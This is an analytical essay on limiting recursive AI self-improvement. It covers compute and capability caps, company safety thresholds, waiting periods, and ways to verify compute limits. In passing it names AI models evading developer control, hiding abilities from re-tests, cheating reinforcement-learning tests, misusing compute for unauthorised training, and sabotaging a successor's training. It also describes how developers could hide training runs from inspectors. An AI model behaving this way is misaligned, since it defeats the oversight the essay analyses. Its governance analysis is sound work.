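A cap on compute can also miss distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's first bill covered distilled models whose own compute cost more than $5 million, but the definition in the final law doesn't mention distillation, and neither does California's. The European Commission's guidelines add the teacher's compute to the student's, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines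 on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This works best when one company owns both models, because a developer whose student learned from a rival's chatbot may not know how much compute the rival used.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* take the same principle much further. If another AI model generated some of a model's training data, the total includes the compute used to train that other model, and any models that supplied data to it, and so on back. Suppose each generation uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP of its own and learns from data that the previous generation wrote. The total grows by 2 × 10^26 each time, so the fifth generation reaches Aguirre's cap of 10^27 and the sixth is illegal, even though no single run has grown. This would limit a chain of self-improvement as well as the size of a model.

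But the counting stops wherever a human has made a "significant change" to the input. Companies would have a strong incentive to argue that even a person's light edit of the training data was significant enough to reset the count. Compute used on trial models that people decide to discard isn't counted either. Since experiments can use most of a company's research compute, much of the work that produces better algorithms could fall outside the cap.

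### Turning an ability into a legal line

A capability cap limits what a model can do, however little compute that takes, so it avoids the problem of erosion. Legislators first have to name the abilities to cap. SB 53 already lists dangers that include expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models evading their developer's control. It lets each large developer set its own thresholds for the abilities behind those dangers. The ability most relevant to runaway progress is AI research.

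Aguirre would instead sort AI systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two of them would need registration before training and an approved safety case (a documented argument that the risks are acceptable) before deployment. A system strong in all three would also need a government-approved safety plan before training. Anything above the compute caps would be illegal. Broad properties are harder to evade than a list of abilities, but harder to apply. For example, "strong autonomy" means carrying out multi-step tasks without significant human oversight. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI's research intern meets that definition, since it can do some tasks that take people days but still needs supervision.

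A specific ability, such as breaking into computer networks, is easier to test, but the law would have to specify the number of attempts as well as the maximum score. If a model breaks into a test network in 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89%. A limit of 50% would therefore permit the model if the test allows one attempt and forbid it if the test allows ten. The law would also have to specify the model's tools and computing budget and how to score cheating, which made a large difference to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

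The legal line then has to be lower than the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. One way to calculate it is

legal line = danger level − measurement error − later gains − growth before the next test

Suppose a capability index puts the danger level at 180 points and has a standard error of 3. A margin of about 5 points covers measurement error with 95% confidence. Better prompts and tools might add 4 points after the test. If the next test is three months away and the developer's models improve by 16 points a year, growth adds another 4. The cap would then be set at 167. If progress doubles in pace, the allowance for growth rises to 8 points and the cap drops to 163, unless the regulator tests twice as often. Models with downloadable weights would need a wider margin, since Aguirre argues that regulators should assume users will remove any safeguards they can.

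The figure of 180 is the hardest to justify. Miotti and Wasil suggest working back from an acceptable level of risk, as nuclear regulators do. They say the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactors to keep the increase in cancer risk for nearby residents below 0.1%. Engineers can calculate such risks partly from long records of how pumps and valves fail. No comparable record links an AI's test score to the probability of a catastrophe, so experts would have to set the danger level largely by judgement.

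Jafari and colleagues treat the margin between capability and a ceiling as a control problem. Operators use power limits and evaluation gates to keep capability below the ceiling, and tighten them as the margin shrinks. In a simple version, a developer 20 points below the ceiling may gain at most 20 points a year, and one 10 points below it at most 10, so capability would approach the ceiling without passing it. This requires developers to measure capability continuously and control how fast it grows, but in practice a single new model could gain more than the whole margin.

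### When the ability appears after training

A regulator can block a training run before it starts if it would exceed a compute cap. But a developer can exceed a capability cap before anyone knows, because it learns what a model can do by building it. Testing intermediate versions during training would give earlier notice. If one of them exceeded the cap, the rule could require the developer to stop training, move the model to a secure environment and stop using it, including for work on its successor, until an outside evaluator had tested it.

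Someone would then have to decide what happens to the model. The developer could try to remove the ability and test again, but a model that passes the second test may still have the ability and either hide it better or show it only with a different prompt. Miotti and Wasil wrote in 2023 that no developer had safeguards that provably remove dangerous capabilities. Deleting the model is safer, but the developer loses a very expensive asset. Aguirre warns that once a system exists, people are under enormous pressure to use it and are tempted to leak or steal it, and therefore prefers to stop development before the system exists.

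Miotti and Wasil object to relying on tests for dangerous abilities. Nobody has a complete list of such abilities, and people often discover what a model can do long after millions have started using it. They would make developers prove safety instead, for example by showing that a model can't deceive people on its own or that getting around its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But they concede that experts don't know how to prove safety in practice. Until someone does, a strict version of their rule would in effect ban every model above the threshold.

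### One model under both caps

Cedar is an imaginary model that its developer plans to train with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute cap is 10^26 FLOP. The capability cap is a score of 60% on a hacking test, on which experts consider a score of 75% dangerous. The table shows what each cap would do on its own.

| Date | Event | Compute cap | Capability cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The developer submits its plan | Forbids the run until the developer cuts it to 9 × 10^25 FLOP | No effect |
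| June | The finished model scores 57% | No effect | Permits the model |
| August | With better tools, the same model scores 68% | No effect | Forbids further use |
| The following June | A rival matches Cedar with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Permits the rival's model | Forbids the rival's model |

For simplicity, the table assumes that the smaller and larger versions of Cedar would score the same. The compute cap produced a clear result in January, but it forced the developer to use less compute without making Cedar any less dangerous. By the following June it was much too loose, since the rival could legally have used three times as much compute as it did. The capability cap caught both models. Its margin also worked, because Cedar crossed the legal line in August while still below the danger level.

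The drawback of the capability cap was that Cedar was legal for two months, during which its developer could use it for anything, including research on the next model. By August, Cedar might have written much of its successor's training code, and a ban on using Cedar would not undo that work.

The two caps are more useful together. A low compute threshold can identify the models that need testing, as in Miotti and Wasil's proposal and Aguirre's tiers, and a higher one can forbid training runs that are too large to risk without knowing the result. Models between the two thresholds would be allowed or forbidden based on their test scores. To close the gap between June and August, the rules would also have to keep Cedar out of AI research until evaluators had tested it with the best tools available.

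## Can limits be set on how far and how fast AI builds its successors?

Cedar's developer could legally spend two months using its new model to write the next one. Caps on compute and capability don't prevent this because they limit which models a company may build or keep, while runaway progress depends on how the company uses them. A developer or a government could instead directly limit the use of AI to build its successors, by restricting how much of the research AI does or by requiring a delay before each new model is used for that research.

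### The companies' own thresholds

In its first safety framework, from 2023, OpenAI warned that self-improving AI could produce a "concentrated burst of capability gains" that people could not react to in time, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since written thresholds for automated research into their frameworks. The table paraphrases the 2025 versions for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the July 2026 version for Anthropic.

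| Company | What crosses the threshold | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
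| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than the historical rate | Protect the model better against theft and review safety before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | The same, with stronger protection |
| Anthropic | AI can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or has helped to double the pace of progress | Pursue security and monitoring goals and publish a risk report with outside review |

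OpenAI's upper threshold requires the firmest action, but only very fast progress triggers it. If OpenAI took three months to confirm a fivefold speed-up, AI would advance as much in that time as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. An AI system that outperforms research scientists might give an earlier signal, but participants in CSET's workshop knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or setting strategy. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that since 2025 OpenAI has also allowed itself to relax the framework's requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

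Google DeepMind's plan focuses heavily on preventing theft, which fits how the company described the risk. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's concern about "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". Better security helps protect a model from theft but does not slow Google's own use of it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a doubling in the most detail. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the pace of progress in overall capability, compared with both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

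Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so at double the pace it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not double the pace, because progress doesn't speed up in proportion to research effort. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean either doubled progress or doubled output per researcher.

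Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its capability index is an obvious candidate, but on the April chart the measured acceleration ranged from just under twofold to more than fourfold, depending on the choice of break point.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. The upper threshold was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress.

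On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold. It conceded that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy*. An earlier version had allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if it was far enough below the next thresholds or the required safeguards were ready. A company that is not allowed to store a model has to stop building it, so this rule could have forced a pause regardless of what competitors did.

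The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

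At the research threshold, Anthropic still commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These goals include experimental security projects and central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for threats and suspicious behaviour. Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals rather than hard commitments. Under the far more demanding industry recommendations, a developer should make a strong case that neither state-backed thieves nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves.

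If Anthropic has built a model past the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it does promise to require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Such evidence would be hard to get because OpenAI and Google are close behind or level. Anthropic also made clear in April that it remains free to pause at any time.

The change is partly defensible, because a promise that a company would abandon under commercial pressure offers little protection, and outsiders might rely on it for years before finding out. But crossing the threshold, which once might have required development to stop, now mainly requires more security work and documentation. The current policy also has no threshold for entry-level research, although a separate one covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier thresholds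 with milder measures might be sensible.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In a comment quoted by Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared METR's November report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already passed the point of "dramatic acceleration".

METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly below a doubling, but the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, and METR thinks the pace could well rise further. The causal test is easier to meet because automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

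Anthropic's best counterargument is that its policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier pace. METR concedes that the company's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and if it was, Anthropic may still be well short of a doubling.

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Sam McCandlish did not update that assessment in his November 5 reply to METR, which ETV Bharat quotes in full, but the analysis he promised is also meant to cover where Anthropic stands against its policy.

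If Anthropic decides that a model is past the threshold, it must get an external review of any risk report that covers the model and omits important information from the public version. A company reluctant to face a review could avoid one by reading ambiguous data in its own favour, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can demand a review regardless. Even if Anthropic agreed with Cotra, its policy would not require it to slow down.

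### Thresholds proposed by outsiders

In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a simpler rule: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues object that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. An engineer who receives 240 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and could approve them all without understanding any.

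The paper was written at institutions in the United States, China and Canada, and its own proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The proposal sets two thresholds, each with two safeguards.

A developer reaches Threshold One when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. This is hard to measure. One reading of METR's figures implies that AI makes Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, so removing it would cut the pace by about 38%. If output fell in proportion to staff, halving the staff would cut output by 50%, and Anthropic would be below the threshold. But AI research also depends heavily on compute. If staff account for only a third of research input, halving them would reduce output by about 21% (0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.79), and Anthropic would be past the threshold.

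A company could test one side of the comparison by switching off the AI agents used by randomly chosen teams for a week, but it almost certainly wouldn't lay off half its staff to test the other side.

Clymer and colleagues want developers to thoroughly understand, by Threshold One, how they train, test and safeguard their systems, even if agents do most of the work. They also want tools that detect agents misusing large amounts of compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. Developers shouldn't let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. That creates a problem for Anthropic's plan to have AI search its development logs, because the logs may soon be too long for people to read.

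Threshold Two concerns the speed of improvement. It requires four things at once:

- AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year;
- those capabilities would be enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people;
- getting there takes less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training at the time;
- the agents need no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give.

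By then, developers should promptly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that AI-accelerated research creates, including risks from models they use only internally. They should also be able to protect their software from well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves.

A developer can't safely test whether agents have passed Threshold Two by letting them try, so it would have to forecast this. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that agents may never cross the threshold, if cheap and rapid improvement through software proves impossible. They describe both thresholds as communication tools rather than triggers for action. In April 2025, they estimated that most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare. A developer that started then would finish them in spring 2027 at the earliest, shortly before the date by which Todd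 projects that Claude could lead Anthropic's research.

A threshold could also depend on how a developer sets up its AI systems. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards and how to tell true RSI from routine AI development. A model that drafts code for a person to approve is much less worrying than the same model with permission to choose experiments, launch training runs and edit the tests that its successor has to pass. A rule could require stronger safeguards whenever one system holds all three permissions, whatever its benchmark scores. Inspectors can check permissions far more easily than abilities, though people may ignore the written permissions in practice.

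Some campaigners want limits set before the terms are defined. In September 2026, after several heads of state had called for control of frontier AI, the Future of Life Institute responded with *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). The statement endorsed a demand by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, that countries press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, until research has made it safe, but it didn't specify how much use would be too much. A company that counts any AI contribution as RSI would have to limit nearly all of its research, while one that applies the term only to full autonomy could say it isn't doing RSI.

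According to thezvi's essay *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to report to the government how much of the AI development loop they have automated. Such reports would at least show what a limit would have to restrict. The essay also discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who thinks people can keep control only if something caps the rate of progress, but knows of no good way to set or enforce such a cap.

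A temporary pause would avoid the need to choose a rate. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, gives four options, the first and simplest of which is a mandatory pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The group thinks the US government could limit the pace of AI progress today with little setup, though preparation would make the limits cheaper and more effective.

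### The waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive rejects a pause in AI development but wants to limit its speed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are strong enough for this, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

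At the end of November, Amodei (2026) made speed limits against full recursive self-improvement one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to advance the next frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

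Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait after training ends for models that advance the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study a new model's properties, and that models cleared for internal use may do security and safety research in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait later. Amodei presents it as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

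A waiting period has one theoretical advantage over a fixed cap on compute, which is that it limits the number of generations per year however capable the models become. In the earlier example of Good's route, each generation takes half as long as the last, so any number could fit into two years. If all work on the successor stopped for 60 days after each generation, no more than about six could fit into a year. Each generation might still bring larger gains than the last, but people would have at least 60 days to examine it.

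This works only if the research stops, but neither Anthropic's rule nor the proposed law requires that. Both hold back only the newest model, so older models and human researchers can continue the research.

### How much time a wait would buy

The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October, so a six-week interval between models is plausible. If nobody could work on the next model during a 14-day wait, each generation would take 56 days instead of 42, and the pace would fall by a quarter.

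If the previous model keeps working during the 14-day wait, and the new one would make research a third faster, the old model does in those 14 days what the new one would have done in 10.5. The wait therefore adds 3.5 days. Each generation takes 45.5 days instead of 42, and the pace falls by only 8%.

| Length of wait | No research during the wait | Old models continue, each new one a third faster | Old models continue, each new one a tenth faster |
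|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25% slower | 8% slower | 3% slower |
| 60 days | 59% slower | 26% slower | 11% slower |
| 90 days | 68% slower | 33% slower | 16% slower |

With waits of 60 or 90 days, the successor may be finished before the developer can use its predecessor, so for part of the time the developer has to use a model two generations old. The table includes this effect.

The assumption that each model makes research a third faster is probably generous. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, or 3.3 points in six weeks. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each point raises productivity by 9%, which compounds to about a third over six weeks. But their figure relies on a staff estimate that they consider very likely too high, and higher productivity doesn't speed up progress in proportion. On these figures, Anthropic's 14-day wait probably slows progress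 by less than a tenth.

The effect could be smaller still if generations overlap, because a developer already training the next model when the current one finishes may need little research help during those two weeks. A wait slows progress most after a big jump in capability. If a new model would double the speed of research, a 60-day wait would stretch the six-week generation to 72 days and slow the pace by 42%.

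*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because the waits add up over successive AI models. Both fall far short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for, because research continues during each wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

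These results depend on one model of how progress will unfold, and they measure only how long superintelligence is delayed. A wait could be worthwhile even if that delay were tiny. For example, if a new model has a hidden tendency to sabotage experiments, 60 days of testing might reveal it before the model has written any of its successor's code. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

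### What counts as capabilities research?

Much safety work also makes models more capable. Suppose a new model finds a flaw that lets models cheat on the tests used in reinforcement learning. Fixing the flaw would stop training from rewarding fake solutions, which would make the model's successor both more honest and better at real tasks. A regulator could reasonably call the fix capabilities research even if the developer reasonably described it as safety work.

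Anthropic decides such cases itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the exemption in the 14-day rule falls exactly on this boundary, which the company draws.

A legal definition based on the purpose of the work would be simple to write, but it would depend on what researchers say they intended. A definition based on results would be more objective, but nobody would know whether a change had raised the successor's capability until the successor existed. The law could instead list forbidden activities, such as designing training data or improving the training code, though the list would need frequent updates as methods changed.

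Tracing where the new model's work ends up may be more practical. The developer would keep anything the model writes out of its successor's code, training data and reward tests until the waiting period ended, unless an outside evaluator approved an urgent fix. The developer would also have to record which model produced each change, so that evaluators could check for violations without judging anyone's motives. The records would miss a researcher who asks the new model for a better algorithm and then types it in by hand. Restricting access to the staff who test the model would make that harder.

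A broader ban on internal use would make the boundary much less important. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. But a complete ban would stop the safety research that the waiting period is meant to allow.

The law would also have to specify when the waiting period starts. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and one from late in the run may be nearly as good as the final version. If the wait begins only when training ends, a developer could use such a version while training continues. If the rule applies only to large gains, a developer could also avoid it by making many small updates. A regulator would therefore have to measure the gain since the last model that completed a wait, rather than since the previous update.

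Amodei would give a qualified agency the power to lengthen the wait. The same kind of agency could set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety, though he hasn't proposed values for those thresholds. Embedded evaluators could help inspect the work, but thezvi worries that a determined company could game its risk reports and that outside tests and audits might have no enforcement power.

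The agency would also need enough staff. If five developers each finished a model every six weeks, it would receive about 43 models a year and, with a 60-day wait, would have about seven under review at any time. The European Commission's evaluation unit, which had 36 people in August, could assign about five to each model. If developers could use a model in research once the wait ended, even without the agency's approval, a backlog would mean that some models were used before anyone had examined them. Requiring approval would prevent this, but the agency's delays would then hold up developers, who would press it to approve models faster.

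## How could anyone check that a cap is being kept?

An agency that approves models can examine only the ones it knows about. A developer could report one training run and carry out another, or keep chips in a building it never mentions. Every cap therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the developer's word.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four checks. Two test whether a developer's chips did the work it reported and whether the resulting models have the properties that the rules require. The other two look for spare capacity at known data centers and for undisclosed chips. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so good coverage of the other three doesn't help much.

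### How big is an illegal training run?

An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Over 90 days, one chip does

10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws, therefore takes about 32,000 chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so the whole run needs about 45 megawatts.

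| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Would satellites find a single site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | Very probably |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | Probably, unless someone hides it |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Probably not |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | No |

The last column is based on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines how well each detection method works as sites get smaller. The paper also compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of these set a cap on training compute, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. One ordinary-looking building could hold an entire training run at either of the two strictest caps.

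Analysts can identify a large data center in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Removing that heat requires rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

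Electricity records can also help reveal a data center, which draws a heavy load that hardly changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads. The verifier needs the utility's cooperation to get these records, whereas satellites can photograph any country without its permission.

Both methods exist today, but they show only that a large computing site is probably there, and they are much less effective when a state is trying to hide one. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult but don't rule it out.

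### Why the target keeps shrinking

A site with 10,000 H100s does about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is roughly the lowest cap that could be policed by satellite, and only if the developer wants to finish that quickly, because the same site would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If the gain is 1.6-fold a year, for example, the power needed for a 10^26 run falls from 45 megawatts to 11 in three years and to less than 7 in four.

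Better algorithms make this worse because the cap has to fall as they improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, and an illegal training run would need only about 0.4 megawatts on the chips of that time. A verification system that works well when governments sign an agreement could miss most violations three years later.

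A developer could also spread a run over many sites. Ten buildings with 3,200 H100s each could together do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and each would draw less than 5 megawatts. The sites would have to exchange data throughout the run, and heavy traffic between unexplained buildings might reveal them, but some newer training methods need to exchange much less data. Baker and colleagues count all the chips under one party's control as a single cluster, wherever they are. Under that definition, a developer couldn't avoid a legal limit by splitting up its chips, but the buildings would be no easier to find.

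### Tracking chips from the factory

A register of chip locations would track each chip from the factory to the data center where it is installed. Seven of the eight proposals include one. A register is feasible because few firms make chips, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If a government refused to let anyone track a factory's output, the other parties could try to cut off the factory's supply of machines.

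The closest thing today to a register of AI chips is a set of public estimates by Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. If those chips are roughly as powerful as H100s, they could carry out about thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the chips.

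A chip register that was 99% complete would still miss about 200,000 chips, enough for six runs of 10^26 FLOP, or more than 600 runs of 10^24 FLOP. A smuggler would need to divert only forty standard servers to supply one of the smaller runs.

Location checks could narrow these gaps. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs a reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) include location checks among the measures the United States could put in place in about a year. They note that checks designed for export controls could later help monitor international agreements.

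If the register included every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But any chips they missed would become more useful as training became more efficient. A hidden cluster of 3,200 H100s can do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years the same cluster could train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

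### Checking what known chips are doing

Many developers rent their chips, so cloud providers could report who their large customers are and how much compute they use. A 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 69 million chip-hours. If providers had to report every customer who used more than a million, a developer would need about seventy front companies to avoid being reported. A 10^24 FLOP run takes only about 700,000 chip-hours, which is below that threshold. A company that owns its data centers would also go unreported unless the same duty applied to it. Providers already meter usage for billing, and Avellar and Grunewald think checks on who gets access to compute could also be in place in about a year.

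These reports say how much computing took place but very little about its purpose. Devices on or beside the chips could reveal more.

Some AI chips already have useful security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing can protect a program's data while the chip certifies what it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) outlines ways for similar hardware to report how much compute is used, or to stop working without a valid license. But a rival state would have to trust that the chip's maker had not left a hidden way in, and older chips without good security might need replacing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" that checks whether the AI chip's work follows the rules. It is meant to fit existing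 chips and servers if possible, but is still at the research stage.

A network tap outside the chips copies the data they exchange, and the developer declares which programs it ran. The verifier reruns random stretches of the work on a small cluster that both sides have secured and compares the results. If 5% of the stretches don't match the declaration, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. In practice, reruns of honestly declared work can differ slightly from the original, and a dishonest developer could design code and data to pass the comparison.

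*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic when the two sides can't agree on a processor to trust. The recording would provide raw evidence for later checks, but it wouldn't cover chips outside the cluster.

As a cruder test, the verifier can use power meters inside a data center to estimate its total computation, then compare the estimate with the work the developer declared. If the estimate is accurate to within 5%, a developer with 100,000 H100s at the site could hide the work of 5,000 of them. In 90 days those chips could do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to break a cap of 10^25 but not one of 10^26.

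Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all these devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) estimates that hardware mechanisms may take several years to develop and deploy.

Inspectors can already count chips, compare serial numbers with a register and confirm that a closed site is still switched off. But a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace to distinguish it from a permitted one, so they have nothing comparable to the uranium enrichment levels that nuclear inspectors can measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable today but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously.

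A low cap would require many more inspections, because smaller data centers would have to be checked too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If one team can inspect 100 sites a year, annual visits would take 4 to 14 teams for the first group and 100 to 300 for the second.

When inspectors can't tell what a site's chips are doing, an agreement could require the owner to switch them off. This is the most reliable method that Koopmanschap and Barten consider, but also the most expensive for the owner. It makes a complete halt easier to verify than a limit that allows only some training.

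### Staff who might talk

Secret training runs need staff, and interviewers could question them separately and look for contradictions. Whistleblower programs could protect and reward those who come forward. Both methods can uncover violations that no device would detect, including a hidden data center, and neither needs new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available options, along with ordinary intelligence work, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

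Suppose each person who knows about an illegal run has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87% if 100 people know, but 18% if only ten do. Whistleblowing therefore becomes less effective as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people are needed.

Whistleblowers also need legal protection. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. A law like this can do little for an engineer whose own government ordered the violation. Baker and colleagues discuss how an international program could shield people from their own governments. They favor narrow, confidential reports to the verifier over public leaks, because companies and governments would reject a system that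 exposed their secrets.

Several methods together are more likely to catch a violation than one. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. Interviews and whistleblower programs aren't independent, because both will probably fail if the staff are loyal or frightened.

### What no chip count can reveal

The chip register, satellite images and electricity meters would not reveal a better training method. If a developer found one that halved the compute needed for its next model, its effective compute would double even if it ran the same chips in the same building, for the same number of hours and on the same power.

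Limits on automation have the same problem. In the imagined case of Alder, the company froze the compute that AI agents may use for research. A data center full of agents writing training code looks almost the same as one that answers customers' questions, because the chips in both are running a finished model. Network taps could help show which model was running and what it wrote, but someone would still have to work out whether the output went into the model's successor.

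An inspector checking Alder's freeze would need the company's labels for each computing job and some way to test whether the company had labelled the jobs honestly. Checking a waiting period would require records of which model wrote each code change. The inspector would have to talk to the reviewers to check that human review was more than a formality. All of this information is inside the company, and much of it isn't written down.

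Testing only the finished model is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks can arise during internal use, long before release. For instance, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack in July, because the behavior behind it appeared much earlier in development.

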